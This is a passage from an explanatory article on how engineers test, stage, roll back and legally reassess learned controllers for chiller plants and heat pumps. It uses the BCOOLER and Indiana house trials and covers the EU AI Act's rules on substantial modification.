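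The trial in the Indiana house was less well protected against changes over time. Mulayim and colleagues alternated between model predictive control and the ordinary thermostat during the winter of 2022–23, but ran the learned controller two years later and compared it with the thermostat data from that earlier winter. Any change in the house or its heat pump in between would be counted as an effect of the learned controller. They also adjusted for weather by assuming that each controller saves the same percentage at every outdoor temperature, which was clearly not true of BCOOLER.

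### How many days a comparison takes

Matching removes only part of the variation between days. Let $\sigma$ be the typical spread that remains in a day's energy use, and $\delta$ the saving, both in per cent. Suppose the engineers want an 80% chance of detecting a real saving and accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. Each controller then needs about

$n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2/\delta^2 \approx 15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$

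days. The table assumes a spread of 10% and independent days.

| True saving | Days per controller | Length of an alternate-day test |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 10 | 3 weeks |
| 9% | 20 | 6 weeks |
| 5% | 63 | 4 months |
| 3% | 174 | 11 months |
| 1% | 1,570 | 9 years |

Three months of alternate days would be enough to detect a saving of about 6%, so BCOOLER's savings of 9% and 13% were large enough to detect. But an updated controller is usually compared with its own previous version, and the difference may be only 3%. Detecting that would take 11 months, during which the plant could go through a cleaning, a recalibration and several software updates, so the result would no longer apply to the plant in its current state.

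A spread of 10% may also be optimistic. The Indiana trial had 23 days of learned control and 65 of thermostat control, and its uncertainty range was about 3 to 38%. By the same formula, that range implies a daily spread of about 38%, and detecting a 9% saving would then take nine months per controller. The conversion is rough because Mulayim and colleagues compared fitted lines rather than averages. When they also adjusted for indoor temperature, the range narrowed to about 4 to 12%, which implies a spread of 8%.

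That second adjustment, however, leaves out the energy that the controller saved by keeping the house colder. If engineers match days on something the controller influences, such as supply-water temperature, they remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. They can safely match on weather because the controller doesn't affect it.

Given these numbers, Luo and colleagues could not test the parts of BCOOLER separately. They list eight measures they took to make it work. If each saved 3% of the plant's energy, testing the system with and without each one in turn would take more than seven years. The published savings are therefore the combined effect of everything they did, including the engineers' continued work fixing the software and adjusting the limits. These savings give little guidance on which part an update can safely change.

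### Asking the model about one action

Some faults can be found without a trial. BCOOLER's team, for example, ran sensitivity tests on its networks to check the direction and size of the predicted response to a single action. In one test, the team took a record in which the chillers had a setpoint of 42°F, raised or lowered the setpoint by 0.5°F, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one.

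Luo and colleagues combined the tests into one score by dividing each error by a typical size for that relationship and averaging the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose that raising a setpoint by 0.5°F should lower power by 4 kW, and the typical size is 10 kW. A model that predicts a fall of 3.5 kW scores 0.05, and one that predicts a fall of 0.5 kW scores 0.35. They took the typical size from the variation in the real trend for most relationships, but chose it by hand for energy because most of the variation in energy use came from the weather.

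Mulayim and colleagues needed a similar check before their trial. Some of their candidate models predicted the house's temperature more accurately than the one they used, which had an error of 0.64°C. But when the researchers simulated an hour of full heating, these models seemed to underestimate its effect considerably. A controller that relied on one of them would have misjudged the effect of heating, which was the only thing it could control.

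After a change to the plant, the tests may need updating. A warmer chilled-water setpoint should reduce the compressor's work both before and after a cleaning, but the size of the reduction can change. The direction of some effects can change too. If one of two chillers is fouled, the load above which running both uses less power than running one will move, so at loads near that point, the effect of starting the second chiller can reverse. A new model that has correctly learned this could fail a test that engineers wrote for the plant before the change.

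### Replaying recent records

Engineers can also quickly test the updated model by holding back the latest records from training and checking how well the model predicts them. The held-back records have to date from after the latest change, or the test will favour a model of the old plant. The test covers only actions the plant took. If the new policy would have chosen 46°F where the records have 44°F, there is no recorded outcome for 46°F, so engineers have to rely on a model's estimate.

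The hotel system described earlier scores each night's new policy on data from Sundays left out of training. This has two weaknesses. If a thermometer is recalibrated on a Tuesday, the system has no test data that reflects the change until Sunday, five days later. Occupancy may also differ between Sundays and working days.

Testing a new version every night also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose a version that is no better than the current one has a 5% chance of passing. If one such version is tested each night for 28 nights and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{28}$, or 76%. Engineers can therefore use a replay score to reject a version that predicts badly or breaks a limit on recorded data, but a good score should only qualify a version for further testing, preferably on days that played no part in earlier decisions.

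### Choosing settings before the controller learns

A controller that keeps learning after release also needs a suitable learning rate, which sets how far each new record moves its weights. Trying several rates on a real plant would take months. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to choose the rate from old records at a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. They built a model of the plant's sensor readings, ran a learning program in it at different rates, and checked whether the rates that did best in the model also did best on later records from the plant. The model had to rank the rates correctly, but its forecasts of the readings did not have to be accurate.

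Ordinary neural networks predicted one step at a time, fed each prediction back in as the next input, and tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps. A better method used recorded data instead of a network for the forecast itself. At each step it found the three recorded moments most like the present one and continued with what had followed one of them. It could therefore run for 30,000 steps without producing a reading that the plant had never had. The researchers built five such models, each leaving out a different fifth of the records, and judged each learning rate by its worst rank among the five. For the three sensors they studied, these models generally ranked the rates correctly.

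Changes in the plant were harder to simulate. The researchers trained a prediction program on six months of records, built the plant model from another six, and tested on data from one week, one month and three months later. On the real data, very small learning rates worked well at one week, because little had changed. By three months, higher rates worked better because the program needed to adapt faster. In the simulation, moderate rates worked best throughout. The model reflected the fact that plants change, but not how much this one had changed by a given month. Starting the simulation from moments that resembled the test period hardly helped, even though this required data from the test period, which nobody would have in advance.

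The program also only made predictions and did not control anything. A model of a chiller would have to represent the effect of each action, which is hard to learn from records in which actions hardly varied. A model that can only replay recorded moments also cannot simulate a cleaned chiller if the log contains no cleaning. The method looks useful for ruling out bad settings, but not yet for deciding how fast a controller should adapt to a particular repair.

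### Parallel running, staged release and rollback

Engineers next connect the new version to live readings and log its decisions without carrying them out. This reveals missing readings, wrong units, decisions that arrive too late (BCOOLER had one minute for each) and situations in which no action satisfies all the limits. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's choices with those of Trane's program. When comparing two versions of a learned controller, engineers can start with the moments when their decisions differ most and investigate why.

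Parallel running cannot test how an updated controller responds to the effects of its own corrections, because the version in control determines the next reading. In the earlier example of a controller that corrected errors 2.5 times too strongly, the log would contain somewhat large corrections but not the growing swings they would cause if applied.

A staged release first uses the new version where a mistake would do little harm. The new version might start by controlling one chiller on mild weekday mornings, with an operator watching and narrow limits on each setpoint, then take on whole days, other chillers and finally hot weather. The ENEOS column went through a similar sequence, including six months in which operators approved each action. Before each stage, engineers should write down the conditions for stopping it.

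If a controller completes $n$ independent hours without breaking a limit, engineers can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate is below about $3/n$. A hundred such hours rule out rates above 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 hours, or about four months, and hours in hot weather may need to be counted separately.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version if the new one does badly. This restores a working state in ordinary software, but on a plant the old version may no longer fit the equipment. Suppose engineers repair the thermometer that BCOOLER had learned to offset by 2°F, then release a new policy that misbehaves for an unrelated reason. Returning to the old policy would bring back the 47°F setpoint and make the water 2°F warmer than the limit. Engineers therefore need to store each version with the calibration dates and software versions it was trained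 on, and use the fallback controller if these no longer match the plant's.

### When European law requires a new assessment

The European Union's AI Act applies its main technical requirements to *high-risk* systems, which must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against those requirements, before sale or use. Article 3 defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the system stays with the same user.

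Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could probably give a fairly precise description of a thermometer correction of up to 3°F and the data and tests behind it. Nightly retraining of a whole policy would be harder to describe, and the article does not specify how much detail is enough. *Article 15* adds that providers must reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will distort its later inputs, which is the feedback problem that occurred in the Indiana house.

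None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

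The amendment also makes it less likely that a controller like BCOOLER counts as high-risk. An AI system used only to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate tasks, with no bearing on safety, is not a *safety component* unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that saves electricity in an office chiller plant would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, provided that separate safeguards protect people if it fails, but the rules might cover a program that controls the cooling of a chemical reactor. To count as high-risk, a safety component must also belong to a product that needs an outside assessment or to one of the Act's listed uses. Those uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, for which the provider carries out the assessment itself.

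A separate law covers machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, explains that this regulation replaces the present directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. EUROGIP's examples of AI that affects a machine's safety include anti-collision devices and cameras that detect people, whose functions are very different from choosing an efficient water temperature. Under the July amendment, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The amendment requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions to be carried over include Article 15 but not Article 43, so the exemption for pre-determined learning does not automatically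 extend to machines.

### Maintenance and updates elsewhere in the plant

The definition of a substantial modification covers changes to the AI system, not to the equipment around it. *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment. The table applies this wording to a learned controller that counts as high-risk under the Act. This is an interpretation, and authorities may judge borderline cases differently.

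| Event | Does it require a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| A crew cleans the tubes | No, because the AI system has not changed |
| A technician recalibrates a thermometer | No, for the same reason |
| An update changes a rate limit in the building's own software | Probably not, unless the assessment treated that software as part of the AI system |
| The controller moves to a new operating system | Yes, if the move may affect compliance |
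| The controller retrains within the documented plan | No |
| Engineers retrain it in a way that the plan did not cover | Yes, if the result affects compliance |
| The owner starts using it for a different purpose | Yes |

Whether the law requires a new assessment therefore depends on changes to the software, although much of the practical risk comes from changes in the plant. A recalibration can push a learned controller 2°F past its limit without requiring a new assessment, while a harmless change of operating system might require one. Providers of high-risk systems will still have to monitor them in use and make them as resilient as possible to faults in their surroundings, but the law lets providers decide when to test again.

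When the US Food and Drug Administration authorises a medical device, it can also authorise a plan for future changes. The maker can then make changes that follow the plan without a new submission. This resembles the European exemption but does not cover industrial controllers. In December 2025, American, Australian and other government agencies published guidance that does cover them, as part of *operational technology*, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The guidance advises operators of critical infrastructure on using AI in these systems but creates no approval process.

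For most chiller plants, the owner decides when to test the controller again. A contract or maintenance procedure can name the events that require a check. After a recalibration, for example, the technician could switch to the fallback controller, and the engineers could rerun the sensitivity tests and compare the policy's choices before and after the correction. This takes hours rather than months.
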